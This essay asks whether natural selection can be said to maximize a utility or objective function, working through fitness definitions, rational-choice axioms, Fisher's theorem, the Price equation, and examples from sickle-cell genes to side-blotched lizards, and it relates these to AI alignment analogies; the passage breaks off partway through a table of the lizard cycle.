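# Does evolution have a utility function? Selection processes compared with optimizers that plan

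## What it would mean for evolution to have a utility function

Natural selection is the change in a population that results when heritable variants differ in how much they survive and reproduce. Charles Darwin proposed it to explain how living things could look designed without a designer, and in the early twentieth century geneticists gave it a mathematical form centered on a quantity called fitness. Biologists often say that selection maximizes fitness. Writers on artificial intelligence have adopted this description because natural selection produced human intelligence and so looks like a precedent for training intelligent machines, and some refer to evolution's "utility function". That phrase has an exact meaning in the theory of rational choice and a much looser one elsewhere, and an argument that holds under the loose meaning can fail under the exact one.

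### Fitness

The fitness of a type is the number of surviving offspring (or gene copies) that its members can be expected to leave in a given environment. If fitness meant the number they actually leave, the claim that the fittest leave the most offspring would be true by definition and would explain nothing. Critics have long made this complaint against Darwin's theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*, most philosophers of biology answer that fitness is a disposition, like fragility. A very fit animal can die by accident before it breeds, just as a fragile glass may never break.

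Suppose an island has 1,000 beetles that reproduce without sex, 900 brown and 100 green. A brown beetle leaves one surviving offspring on average and a green beetle leaves 1.2, and these numbers are their absolute fitnesses. Leaving chance aside, the next generation has 900 brown beetles and 120 green ones, so the green share rises from 10 percent to about 11.8. Relative fitness is a type's absolute fitness divided by the population average, which here is 1.02. That gives 1.18 for green and 0.98 for brown, and multiplying a type's present share by its relative fitness gives its share a generation later. If a bad winter halved everyone's offspring, the absolute fitnesses would fall to 0.5 and 0.6 and the next generation would number only 510, but the relative fitnesses would not change. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* accordingly treats absolute fitness as the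 measure for questions about extinction and relative fitness as the measure for whether a new mutation will take over.

Inclusive fitness adds an organism's effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness, to its effects on its own reproduction. Full sisters have a relatedness of one half, so if a bird gives up one chick and this lets her full sister raise three more, the net effect on her inclusive fitness is −1 + ½ × 3, or +0.5. Biologists disagree about whether organisms maximize inclusive fitness.

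Even the expected number of offspring leaves out a good deal. J. B. S. Haldane calculated that a single new mutant with a small advantage *s* has only about a 2*s* chance of establishing itself, so a mutation that gives two percent more offspring dies out some 96 times in 100. The chance also depends on how much offspring numbers vary between individuals. Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* that no single number, such as absolute fitness, captures evolutionary success, even in a very simple model. In their example of organisms that breed continuously, a type with 0.2 births and 0.1 deaths a day leaves two offspring per lifetime, and so does a type with 0.4 births and 0.2 deaths. But the second type's numbers can grow twice as fast, and it gains ground on the first after a disaster that leaves plenty of room.

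Fluctuations in reproduction also affect how fast a type grows. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one type leaves two offspring every year while another alternates between one and three. Both average two, but after ten generations the steady type has 1,024 descendants (the entry prints 512, which is one doubling short) and the other has 243. Growth multiplies across generations, so when good and bad years affect a whole type at once, its long-run growth depends on the geometric mean, which is only about 1.73 for one and three. If good and bad luck affected each individual separately, the ones and threes would average out across a large family and the second type would grow about as fast as the first.

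### Two claims under one phrase

In an online discussion of AI alignment, one participant called humans the most successful new species in history according to evolution's utility function, citing roughly 8 billion people against a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. Another asked why anyone would credit evolution with a utility function when "evolution" is just a name for the results of variation and selection, and did not see how the theory of rational choice could apply. The first replied that rationality and agents were irrelevant, since one can plainly model evolution as optimizing for the number of copies. A third noticed that the two were using different concepts of a utility function. The sceptic meant a function that represents consistent preferences, while the first participant meant any function whose output a process somehow increases.

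A utility function, in the strict sense the sceptic uses, represents an agent's consistent preferences, so that the agent always chooses the option with the highest expected value. An objective function is any quantity that a process tends to raise, whether or not an agent prefers it. The strong claim about evolution is that it has a utility function, and the weak claim is that it has an objective function. Evidence for the weak claim does not count as evidence for the strong one.

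The strong claim is based on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947. It concerns an agent that chooses among lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes come with probabilities. If the agent's preferences meet four conditions, one can assign a number to every outcome such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. The agent must make consistent choices, but it does not have to want anything consciously or know the numbers. Evolution's lack of a mind is therefore not enough to rule out the strong claim.

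If evolution makes choices, the natural candidate for a choice is the replacement of one heritable variant by another. If green beetles displace brown ones, evolution has "chosen" green, and a variant whose number of offspring depends on the weather is a lottery. Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, describes this popular picture, in which "mother nature" chooses the best traits and discards the worst. The philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes it from treating an evolved organism as if it were an agent whose goal is fitness. As the review of Okasha's 2018 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews stresses, a spider may behave as if it had a goal even if the process that made spiders has none. The strong claim depends on applying such "as if" language to the evolutionary process, which biologists seldom do, according to a summary of Okasha's later paper *Concepts of agency in biology*;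 they usually apply it to organisms, genes or groups.

With replacement as the stand-in for choice, one can go through the four conditions.

Completeness requires that for any two options the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Selection compares only variants that exist, so it doesn't rank a wing that no mutation ever produced. One can fill this gap by imagining how that wing would fare against existing ones. Frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's fitness depends on how common it and its rivals are, poses a worse problem. Two types may each win when already common, so which one replaces the other depends on their starting numbers, and there is no ranking of the two types independent of those numbers.

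Transitivity requires that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, grants that evolution can quite possibly violate this, with allele A (one version of a gene) beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. No fixed numbers assigned to the three alleles could fit those outcomes, because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

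The least obvious condition is independence. An agent that prefers A to B should still do so after the same third prospect is mixed into both with the same probability. It follows that a coin toss between two options can never be better than the better of the two. Selection sometimes favors the coin toss. Smith and colleagues discuss annual plants whose seeds either germinate or lie dormant in the soil. In a simple illustration based on such plants, good years and droughts alternate. A germinating seed leaves six seeds in a good year and none in a drought, while a dormant seed has a 90 percent chance of surviving each year. A plant type whose seeds all germinate dies out in the first drought. A type whose seeds all stay dormant goes from 100 seeds to 81 over two years. If each seed germinates with probability one half, 100 seeds become 345 after the good year and about 155 after the drought.

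The same plants pose a problem for continuity, which requires that for any best, middling and worst outcome, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middling one. If all of a type's seeds germinate, any fixed yearly chance of total failure, however small, eventually leads to extinction. No harvest in the other years is large enough to make up for this, so no gamble between a rich harvest and total failure is exactly as good as a middling harvest.

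A defender of the strong claim can reply that the options should be whole lineages rather than seeds, and that selection ranks lineages by their long-run growth rates. That ranking is complete and transitive when the rates do not depend on which competitors are present. But each growth rate is already an average over chance outcomes, so no lotteries are left for evolution to have preferences over, and the theorem does not apply. This leaves only the weak claim, that types can be ordered by a number that selection tends to raise.

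Another easy way to rescue the strong claim is to fit the utility function afterwards. *Defining optimization* points out that any sequence of choices over time maximizes some utility function. A function that gives a high score to whatever happened, and nothing to anything else, fits every history of life equally well and predicts none of it. To be useful, a candidate function has to be specified before the outcome.

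Biologists generally make the weak claim. Birch's *Fitness maximization* quotes a textbook that assumes "natural selection maximizes some measure of fitness", which leaves the choice of measure open. In *God's Utility Function*, Dawkins borrows the economists' term, defines it as "that which is maximized", and holds that in the living world this is the survival of DNA. In his best-known illustration, a cheetah's body looks like a device for killing antelopes and an antelope's like a device for starving cheetahs, and he explains both by the survival of the DNA inside them. However, each lineage of DNA has its own score, and one lineage can raise its score by lowering another's. Lineages compete over DNA survival, but it does not follow that evolution as a whole increases the total across lineages.

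Researchers have long disputed how far even the weak claim holds. The geneticist R. A. Fisher's "fundamental theorem" seemed to guarantee that average fitness always rises, but *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* notes that this reading is correct only under very restrictive conditions. Birch (2015), in *Natural Selection and the Maximization of Fitness*, observes that population geneticists distrust talk of maximization, though it remains widespread elsewhere in biology. He separates four principles called maximization, and argues in his later paper that none of them entails any other. The essay *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, which uses evolution as an analogy for AI training, agrees that evolution cannot want anything and is not coherent enough to count as asking for one thing in particular. It keeps the analogy anyway, arguing that an AI might find human wishes just as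 easy to reinterpret.

### Measuring optimization without a mind

The weak claim becomes more definite with a measure of how much optimization a process has done. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, proposed one in 2008. As he explains it in *Measuring Optimization Power*, the measure needs two inputs: an ordering of the possible outcomes from worse to better, and a way to count them. One then finds what share of all possible outcomes is at least as good as the one the process reached. The smaller the share, the more powerful the process. In bits,

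optimization power = log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one reached).

A stretch of ten DNA letters, each of four kinds, can take 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, forms. If a population ends up with the single best form, the process has reached one of about a million possible outcomes, and its power is 20 bits. If 1,024 forms are at least as good as the one it reached, its power is 10 bits.

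The formula does not refer to thought or foresight, and Yudkowsky means it to cover natural selection. Mutations occur by chance but are not retained by chance, so selection can produce a rabbit over billions of years, whereas shaking a box of atoms will not. Retention greatly shortens the search in the ten-letter example. Blind drawing needs about a million tries on average to hit the best form. If each correct letter helps a little by itself, a search that changes one letter at a time and keeps every improvement needs to try at most 30 changes, three alternatives at each of ten positions.

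Readers objected at the time that the formula ignores the number of trials. A search that blindly drew a million sequences and kept the best would also score close to 20 bits. Yudkowsky accounts for resources separately, defining intelligence as optimization power relative to the resources used, and by that definition he calls evolution "stupid by human standards". The measure also takes the ordering of outcomes as given, so a large number of bits cannot show that evolution has an ordering. As a safeguard, Yudkowsky requires that the ordering improve predictions. A chess player facing Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could predict that it would win without being able to predict its moves, so describing it as having a goal is useful. For a coin that always lands heads, "it wants to land heads" adds nothing to "it always lands heads". If allele A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, he says one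 cannot interpret the resulting cycle as optimization.

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system without using the ordering. Such a system tends to move from a broad set of starting configurations, called the basin of attraction, toward a much smaller target set, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way. The Santa Fe Institute's *basin of attraction* compares the basin to the land from which all surface water drains to one low point. Flint's first example is a short program that approaches the square root of two by repeated correction. If someone overwrites its current estimate while it runs, it still arrives at the same answer. A ball in a valley also qualifies, as does a growing tree, which keeps growing after losing a branch. Billiard balls in motion do not, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest.

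The island beetles pass this test as long as their fitnesses stay fixed. Starting at 10 percent of the population, green beetles reach half in about twelve generations and 99 percent in under forty. A collector who removes half the green beetles along the way sets them back about four generations but does not change where the population ends up. Removing all of them puts the population outside the basin until a new green mutant appears. The answer depends heavily, though, on which system we consider. For a single tree, Flint points out that natural selection may explain where the seed came from, but it does not drive the trunk's growth.

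Yudkowsky and Flint disagree about cycles. Flint allows a target set to be a loop that a system runs through forever. The essay's example, a satellite in orbit, is a poor one because the essay elsewhere excludes satellites on the grounds that they never return to their old path after a nudge. Under Flint's definition, a population that repeats a cycle counts as an optimizing system if it returns to the same cycle after a disturbance, even though it never gets better at anything. That is a reason to treat "optimizing" in this sense as a weaker claim than "raising an objective function".

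### Planning and generality

A ball in a valley meets Flint's definition, so neither of these accounts of optimization can by itself support conclusions about systems that scheme. Such conclusions require two further properties, and a system can have either one without the other.

The first is planning. A planner predicts the consequences of possible actions with a model of the world and acts on the predictions. It can drop a bad idea after merely considering it. A selection process generates variants, tries them out and keeps those that do better, and in nature the trying out happens to living organisms, most of whose failures are deaths. (Abram Demski's distinction between selection and control cuts near the same place.)

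The second is generality, the ability to succeed in many unrelated domains. One reviewer of Flint's essay objected that its definition leaves this out. The reviewer argued that an agent can steer a whole class of worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in, whereas a theory of optimizing systems alone must put pandemics in the same category as AI, since bacteria optimize for infection. A chess program plans but lacks generality. Natural selection may have generality without planning. In a reply beneath *Optimization*, Yudkowsky groups it with human intelligence as working across domains, in contrast to the narrow AI programs of 2008. A strategic general optimizer is a planner that can coordinate many steps toward a goal in many unrelated domains.

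Concrete cases, from a single gene to human beings, can show which of these descriptions fit. Four questions bear on each of them.

1. Is there one function that the process raises from every state? Mathematicians call a quantity that never falls as a system runs a Lyapunov function. If one exists and rises strictly, the system cannot return to an earlier state, so a population that does return rules out every candidate at once.

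2. Is that function represented anywhere, or do observers only read it off afterwards? *Draft: Introduction to optimization* counts evolution as optimization even though it has no target "written down somewhere". Evan Hubinger and colleagues reserve the word "optimizer" for systems that search with an explicitly represented objective.

3. Can the process accept a loss now for a gain later? A dormant seed forgoes a good year and comes through a drought, which looks like foresight. Yet selection favors dormancy only after droughts have killed the seeds that lacked it, so the answer for an organism may differ from the answer for the process that shaped it.

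4. Can the process use in one domain what it found in another? Selection produced both the wing and the digestive enzyme, but that leaves open whether the search for one gained anything from the search for the other.

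## One gene with fixed effects, where average fitness rises

The claim that selection has an objective function is strongest when the fitness of each type never changes. Suppose half the members of an asexual population leave three offspring each and the other half leave four. Average fitness is 3.5. Of every seven offspring, three belong to the first type and four to the second, so the average in the next generation is 3 × 3/7 + 4 × 4/7, or about 3.571. The average rises because the fitter type now makes up more of the population, although neither type has improved.

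A general rule gives the size of the rise. As with the island beetles, each type's new share is its old share times its relative fitness. If one averages fitness again with the new shares and subtracts the old average, w̄, what remains is

change in average fitness = variance in fitness ÷ average fitness.

In the example the variance is 0.25, and 0.25 ÷ 3.5 is about 0.071. *Cumulants, Moments and Selection* (2025) derives the same rule and adds that if one treats fitness as a continuous growth rate, the average rises at a rate equal to the variance, without the division.

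A variance is never negative, so the average cannot fall, and it stops rising only when all the remaining types are equally fit. Average fitness is therefore a Lyapunov function for this population, and the weak claim holds. After ten generations the average is about 3.95, and it cannot exceed 4, the fitness of the fittest type present at the start. The average does not influence the process, because each organism breeds at its own rate, and an observer would need a census of the population to calculate it.

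*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) shows that mutation can lower average fitness even in this simple setting. If one in a hundred offspring of the better type mutates into the weaker one, a population consisting only of the better type drops from an average fitness of 4 to 3.99 in one generation and eventually settles at 3.96. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) accounts for this by adding a mutation term to the variance rule. Selection's contribution stays positive, but the mutation term can make the sum negative.

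### Two copies of a gene

Most animals carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent. Suppose a gene has two variants, and variant 1 makes up a fraction *p* of all copies. If mates pair at random, a fraction *p*² of newborns have two copies of variant 1, 2*p*(1 − *p*) have one of each, and (1 − *p*)² have two copies of variant 2. Let w₁₁, w₁₂ and w₂₂ be the fitnesses of these three genotypes, here meaning their relative chances of surviving to breed.

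A copy of variant 1 shares a body with another copy of variant 1 with probability *p*, and with a copy of variant 2 otherwise. The average fitness of its bearers is therefore w₁ = *p*w₁₁ + (1 − *p*)w₁₂, and for variant 2 it is w₂ = *p*w₁₂ + (1 − *p*)w₂₂. As with the asexual types, variant 1's new share is *p*w₁/w̄. Since w̄ equals *p*w₁ + (1 − *p*)w₂, the change in its share is

Δ*p* = *p*(1 − *p*)(w₁ − w₂) ÷ w̄.

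If one writes w̄ out in full and asks how steeply it rises as *p* increases, the answer is 2(w₁ − w₂). Substituting gives

Δ*p* = [*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ 2w̄] × slope of w̄.

The bracket is never negative, so variant 1 becomes more common where average fitness slopes upward and less common where it slopes downward. The formula alone does not rule out a step large enough to overshoot a peak and land lower on the other side. Birch cites proofs from 1959 that average fitness reliably increases in one-gene models if mates pair at random, genotypes differ only in survival, and fitnesses do not depend on how common each genotype is.

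In 1932 Sewall Wright, a founder of population genetics, pictured selection as a climb to the nearest peak of a landscape whose height is average fitness. For one gene with two variants, as in East Tennessee State University's *Adaptive Topographies* (2003), the landscape is a curve of average fitness plotted against *p*, the frequency of one variant, from 0 to 1.

Sickle-cell anaemia is the standard example. People with two copies of the sickle variant of a haemoglobin gene have the disease, while people with one copy (carriers) have some protection against malaria. Illustrative fitnesses in a malarial region are 0.9 for people without the variant, 1 for carriers and 0.2 for people with two copies. If *p* is the sickle variant's share of all copies of the gene, average fitness is 0.9 + 0.2*p* − 0.9*p*². When the share is 1 percent, the slope is 0.182, and one generation of selection raises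 the share to about 1.1 percent. Average fitness peaks at 0.911 when *p* = 1/9, or about 0.11, and selection then no longer changes the variant's share. At that point, about 79 percent of newborns have no sickle copy, 20 percent are carriers, and just over 1 percent have the disease.

A population made up only of carriers would have an average fitness of 1.0, but their children would average 0.775, because about a quarter would have no sickle copy, half would have one and a quarter would have two. This drop comes from reproduction reshuffling the genes, not from selection, since all the parents were equally fit. Selection then raises the average from 0.775 toward 0.911. So even in this favorable case, average fitness doesn't rise from every state, but it does rise whenever the genotypes are in the proportions that random mating produces, unless the population is already at equilibrium.

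The climb can also end on a peak that is not the highest. Suppose that two copies of the common variant give a fitness of 1, one copy of each gives 0.8, and two copies of a new variant give 1.1. While the new variant is rare, nearly all its bearers have only one copy, and selection removes it. It would spread only if its frequency passed 40 percent, and average fitness would have to fall to 0.92 on the way there. A planner that knew these fitnesses could accept that loss to reach the higher peak. Selection in this model cannot, although a small population may cross the valley by chance. Wright thought such chance events were very important. According to *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (2011), he refined the landscape to support his "shifting balance" theory of evolution, and his main disagreement with R. A. Fisher was over how much chance fluctuations in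 small populations contribute to adaptation.

The result for two variants extends to any number of variants of one gene. Bratus, Novozhilov and Semenov (2017), in *Adaptive Fitness Landscape for Replicator Systems*, explain that average fitness is a strict Lyapunov function, meaning it rises whenever the population is changing, if types interact in pairs and both partners receive the same payoff. Two copies of a gene in one body receive the same payoff because they survive or die together. The population takes the steepest path uphill in average fitness, but only if distance is measured in a way that gives extra weight to changes in rare variants.

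### Fisher's theorem, old and new

In 1930 Fisher announced a "fundamental theorem of natural selection" that seemed much more general. Under this theorem, the rate of increase in fitness equals the genetic variance in fitness. Fisher compared it to the second law of thermodynamics. He meant what geneticists now call the additive genetic variance. We can find it for the sickle-cell gene by plotting each person's fitness against their number of sickle copies (0, 1 or 2) and drawing the straight line that fits best. The slope is the average effect on fitness of swapping a normal copy for a sickle copy, and the additive genetic variance is the variance of the fitnesses predicted by the line.

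Additive variance differs from the total variance that mattered in the asexual example. At the sickle-cell peak, people still differ a lot in fitness, but the best-fitting line relating fitness to the number of sickle copies is flat, because the protection an extra copy gives some people balances the harm it does to others. The additive variance is therefore zero, so selection doesn't change the variant's share.

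Wright and most other early readers took Fisher to mean that a population's average fitness rises at a rate equal to the additive variance and so never falls. Fisher rejected this reading, and *Fisher's Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (Frank and Slatkin, 1992) quotes his denial that a quantity of the kind Wright described exists in natural populations generally. He also pointed out that average fitness, measured as a growth rate, must stay close to zero in the long run, because otherwise the species would overrun the earth or die out. He had even constructed an example of falling average fitness, as Birch notes, yet he continued to describe his theorem as exact.

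*Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear* (Price, 1972) resolved the contradiction by splitting the total change in two. The first part, which equals the additive variance, is the change that would occur if gene frequencies shifted but every average effect stayed the same. The second part, called "environment", covers everything else, including weather, crowding and other species, but also any change in average effects caused by the shift in gene frequencies.

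In the sickle-cell example, with random-mating proportions and the variant at a frequency of one half, the line's slope is −0.35 and the additive variance is about 0.061. For a model that proceeds by generations, Ewens and Lessard (2015) divide this variance by average fitness in *On the interpretation and relevance of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, which here gives a predicted rise of 0.079. Average fitness actually rises by 0.068, from 0.775 to 0.843. As the variant becomes rarer, a larger share of its copies are paired with a normal copy, where they do less harm, so removing them raises average fitness by less than the original line predicted.

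On Price's reading, the theorem is true under very few assumptions but no longer settles whether average fitness will rise. He wrote that selection adapts a species "to live under the conditions that existed an instant earlier". Because those conditions keep changing, he thought average fitness was about as likely to fall as to rise, and he regretted that the theorem did not refer to a fixed standard. A. W. F. Edwards, one of the few who had suspected in the 1960s that Fisher was right, later warned that hill-climbing metaphors are "too crude" for Mendelian inheritance. Warren Ewens, who brought Price's reading to wide attention in 1989, interprets the partial change as the portion one can calculate without knowing who mates with whom. On that view, the theorem does not isolate the effect of selection.

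Alan Grafen defends Fisher on this point in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (2018). He argues that selection works without foresight, so changes in a genotype's fitness after selection has acted should not count as selection's effect. He also proposes that any measure of selection's effect should be zero when all genotypes are equally fit. Fisher's partial change passes this test, but the remaining genetic change does not, because a population of self-fertilizing plants can change in average height without selection. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) likewise attributes changes in gene frequency to selection and changes in average effects to context.

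Birch objects that selection often causes the change in context. When selection makes the sickle variant rarer, it changes the average effect of a sickle copy, and leaving out that change understates what selection has done. Okasha suggested that the partial change is the effect of selection in a constant environment, where the environment includes the rest of the genome. Birch replies that when genes interact, selection cannot act without changing that environment, so Okasha's claim covers only the cases in which average fitness was already known to rise.

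Both sides accept that average fitness can fall overall, which is what matters for an objective function. *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* (Grafen 2020) revives Fisher's own equation for the total change in average fitness, which subtracts two terms from the additive variance, one for a deteriorating environment and one for crowding. If these terms cancel selection's contribution every year, average fitness does not change. Selection's yearly contributions still add up, but their sum does not measure anything the population has gained.

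Frank and Slatkin illustrate this with birds. In many species clutch size varies genetically and birds with larger clutches have higher fitness, yet clutches do not get larger. In the model they discuss, a more aggressive bird wins a larger territory and can raise more eggs, so selection favors aggression. But land is limited, so if the number of birds stays the same, the average territory stays the same size however aggressive the birds become.

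Price also left a more general equation, which applies to any trait *z* that one can measure in parents and offspring:

change in average *z* = [covariance of fitness and *z* + average of (fitness × change in *z* from parent to offspring)] ÷ average fitness.

The covariance is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second term measures differences between parents and their offspring. If *z* is fitness and offspring match their parents, the second term is zero and the equation reduces to the variance in fitness divided by average fitness, as in the asexual example. In the population of carriers, the covariance is zero because all the parents are equally fit, so the second term accounts for the whole fall of 0.225.

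LaGatta (2022), in *The Mathematics of Evolution*, reports the complaint that the Price equation is a mere tautology, and Steven Frank's reply that its generality is a strength because it lets us analyze selection and other changes separately and then add them up. Both points seem right. But the equation holds whether fitness rises or falls, so it cannot be evidence that evolution raises anything.

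### Two genes that interact

Average fitness does not always rise when fitness depends on two genes. In 1964 the mathematician P. A. P. Moran studied a model in which two genes' effects on fitness depend on each other. Deakin (1973), in *The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model*, lists three results from this model: average fitness depends on more than the variants' frequencies, populations generally come to rest at points that are not peaks or other level points of average fitness, and average fitness can fall from one generation to the next.

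A case simpler than Moran's shows how this happens. Imagine a sexual fungus with one copy of each gene. One gene comes as A or a, the other as B or b, and the two must match: AB and ab have a fitness of 1, while Ab and aB have 0.5. Start with half the population AB and half ab, so that average fitness is 1. Half of all matings pair AB with ab. If the genes lie on different chromosomes, half the offspring of those matings are mismatched, which makes a quarter of the new generation. Average fitness falls to 0.875. Selection then removes half the mismatched individuals, but mating produces more, and the average goes on falling to 0.839, then 0.827, and finally about 0.820. All this time each variant's frequency stays at exactly one half, so a landscape drawn over those frequencies would have to show several heights at the same point. (In a real population, chance would eventually make one matched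 pair commoner, and selection would then carry it to fixation.)

Birch attributes the decline to inheritance. Selection favors a variant if its current carriers do better than others, but their offspring inherit it in new combinations, where it may be harmful. Mutation, migration and luck cannot explain the decline.

Frank and Slatkin mention Motoo Kimura's work on when average fitness rises at approximately the rate of the additive variance, and Thomas Nagylaki's upper limits on the error in that approximation. The old reading may therefore be a good approximation even though it fails as a law.

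Some other quantity might rise where average fitness does not. Hastings (1987), in *Monotonic Change of the Mean Phenotype in Two-Locus Models*, found one in a class of symmetric two-gene models in which selection favors an intermediate value of a trait. Average fitness goes up and down, but the population's average trait value always moves closer to the optimum. *The invariance and non-decreasing expectation of an evolutionary path characteristic* (2025) looks for a more general replacement that would also allow for chance. The weak claim therefore remains possible, but Hastings's result covers only one class of models and does not identify a single quantity that evolution raises everywhere.

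### Four meanings of "maximize"

Much of the argument over whether selection maximizes fitness comes from people defending different claims. Birch sorts the claims by whether they concern the population's average fitness or the individual's, and by whether they describe where evolution stops or which way it moves.

| | Where evolution stops | Which way it moves |
|---|---|---|
| **Average fitness** | MAX-A: a population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if its average fitness is at a maximum. | MAX-B: away from equilibrium, selection reliably raises average fitness. |
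| **Individual fitness** | MAX-C: a population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if every organism has the fittest feasible traits. | MAX-D: away from equilibrium, selection reliably moves the population toward the point where every organism has them. |

Claims about where a population stops and claims about which direction it moves don't imply each other. Average fitness might rise whenever a population changes, yet the population could stop changing before it reaches a fitness peak. Populations might also stay at any peak they reached, even if selection seldom brought them to one.

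The sickle-cell gene fits one row but not the other. At equilibrium, average fitness is at its maximum, as MAX-A requires, but only one person in five is a carrier. Carriers are the fittest, so four people in five lack the fittest trait, which MAX-C rules out. The same conflict appears as the population changes. When the variant's frequency is one half, random mating makes half of all newborns carriers. Selection then raises average fitness from 0.775 to 0.911, in line with MAX-B, but reduces carriers to a fifth of newborns, which moves the population further from the goal in MAX-D. Conversely, where fitness depends on what others do, each organism may have the best available response to the rest while average fitness is low.

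One can reconcile the two rows by giving them different timescales. Peter Hammerstein compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes temporary stops, where genetic details hold it, before it reaches a final one. The sickle-cell equilibrium would be a temporary stop, because a mutation that protected carriers from malaria without causing anaemia in people with two copies could still spread. Birch accepts this as support for a long-run version of MAX-C, but not for MAX-D. Whether the streetcar ever arrives depends on suitable mutations turning up before the environment changes. (Grafen's Formal Darwinism project seeks a link between gene frequencies and individual optimality that does not rely on mutation.)

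MAX-A and MAX-B concern what selection does to populations, and they hold for one gene with fixed effects but not for two genes that interact. MAX-C and MAX-D would justify treating organisms as if they had goals. *The purpose of adaptation* argues that Fisher's theorem provides a formal basis for treating them this way, in the sense that organisms will appear designed to maximize fitness even if they never fully succeed. Under Birch's classification, this claim needs a further argument, because the theorem concerns a change in a population's average fitness.

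### Light moths, dark moths

One writer in the debate over AI alignment objects to the phrase "optimizing for fitness" even where average fitness rises. Most peppered moths in England were once light, which hid them from birds on pale bark. When factory soot blackened the trees, dark moths survived better and became common, and when the air cleared, light moths took over again. Both changes can be described as selection raising average fitness, although they went in opposite directions. On this view, selection favors particular traits at particular times, and fitness measures how strongly it favors them.

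The writer supports this with the example of a breeder who prefers light moths. Of 100 moths, 36 have two copies of a "light" variant, 48 have one and 16 have none. The breeder lets all the moths with two copies reproduce, three quarters of those with one and half of those with none. The light variant's share rises from 60 to 67.5 percent in the next generation. The average chance of being allowed to breed also rises, from 0.80 to 0.8375, which is exactly the increase Fisher's theorem gives, since each light copy adds the same amount. The breeder wanted pale moths, so it would be odd to say that the breeder was optimizing for fitness. The fitness figures measure how strictly the breeder selected. The equations stay the same if birds do the choosing, so the writer concludes that fitness isn't the target in nature either.

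A respondent conceded that fitness is loose shorthand for an objective but rejected the comparison because the causal order differs. A breeder can pick a color at random and then arrange for moths of that color to leave more offspring. In the wild, the surroundings determine which color survives better, and that color spreads. The rule that types leaving more descendants become more common therefore explains both reversals, which no preference for a color could do.

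The respondent also compared the moths to a program that learns Go by playing against copies of itself. A tactic may work against weak opponents and stop working once they learn to counter it, but the program is trained to win throughout. The original writer answered that a reversal like the moths' is more like rewarding the program for winning and later for losing. That goes too far, since dark moths on sooty bark were not failing at anything. A better reason to doubt the comparison is that the Go program's training code contains a rule for deciding who won and uses the result to adjust the program. The breeder also has a target, which is paleness. Selection among wild moths has no such rule or target, and "leaving more descendants" describes its outcome.

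The respondent added that the worry about AI holds even without a single fixed objective, as long as drives that served a purpose in one setting can persist in another where they no longer serve it. The writer agreed with that much.

The moth population went from light to dark and back, so no function of its makeup alone can have risen throughout. A function that also depends on the trees can measure how well each moth's color matches the bark. Selection raised this measure while the bark stayed the same, and each change in the bark lowered it. Price found the same division between selection and environment in Fisher's theorem.

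## Side-blotched lizards, where selection goes in circles

England's peppered moths turned dark and then light again because the trees changed. In side-blotched lizards (*Uta stansburiana*), selection can reverse without any outside change, because a male's success depends on which other males live around him. The biologists Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively studied the lizards from 1990 to 1995 on a 250-meter sandstone outcrop in California's Coast Range. Males there have orange, blue or yellow throats, and each color goes with a different way of finding mates.

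Orange males have high testosterone, attack with little warning and hold large territories with many females. They push aside blue males, which defend smaller territories and guard their mates. Yellow males hold no territory. UC Santa Cruz's *The Evolutionary Stable Strategy (ESS)* explains that they look like receptive females and, when a dominant male confronts them, imitate the rapid head-bobbing that females use to turn males away. This fools orange males, so yellow males can mate with females on orange territories, but blue males aren't fooled and hunt the intruders down. Orange therefore beats blue, blue beats yellow, and yellow beats orange. Lively told The New York Times (2026) that Sinervo recognized the pattern as rock-paper-scissors over coffee.

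In their 1996 paper, reprinted in Hilbe's *An introduction to evolutionary game theory* (2025), they estimated a male's fitness from the females in his home range. A female counted in full if no other male overlapped with her, and otherwise the males shared the credit. In 1992, for each additional orange neighbor, a blue male had on average 0.11 fewer exclusive females, while a yellow male had 0.23 more exclusive females and 0.54 more shared ones. Blue males gained 0.25 shared females for each yellow neighbor. Blue was common in 1991, orange in 1992, yellow in 1993 and 1994, and blue again in 1995. The full cycle took four years, or about four generations, since the lizards mature in a year and few live to breed in a second.

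*Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity* (Friedman, Magnani and colleagues, 2017) uses counts that run to 2013 and reports oscillations of four to five years. The longer record matters because a single turn on one outcrop, with between 62 and 127 males a year, would be weak evidence for a cycle.

### A few generations of the game

For the island beetles, a type's new share was its old share times its relative fitness. The replicator equation applies the same rule when fitness depends on the shares themselves:

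new share of a color = old share × that color's fitness ÷ average fitness.

Suppose, for illustration, that a male has a fitness of 1.5 if all his rivals are the color he beats, 1 if they are his own color, and 0.5 if they are the color that beats him. In a mixed population, his fitness is the average of these numbers weighted by the shares. If *o*, *b* and *y* are the shares of orange, blue and yellow, then

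- orange's fitness = 1 + ½(*b* − *y*)
- blue's fitness = 1 + ½(*y* − *o*)
- yellow's fitness = 1 + ½(*o* − *b*).

Start with 60 percent blue and 20 percent of each other color. Orange then has a fitness of 1.2, blue 1 and yellow 0.8, so the next generation is 24 percent orange, 60 percent blue and 16 percent yellow. Repeating the calculation gives these percentages:

| Generation | Orange | Blue | Yellow |
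|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 60.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 24.0 | 60.0 | 16.0 |
| 2 | 29.3 | 57.6 | 13.1 |
| 3 | 35.8 | 52.9 | 11.3 |
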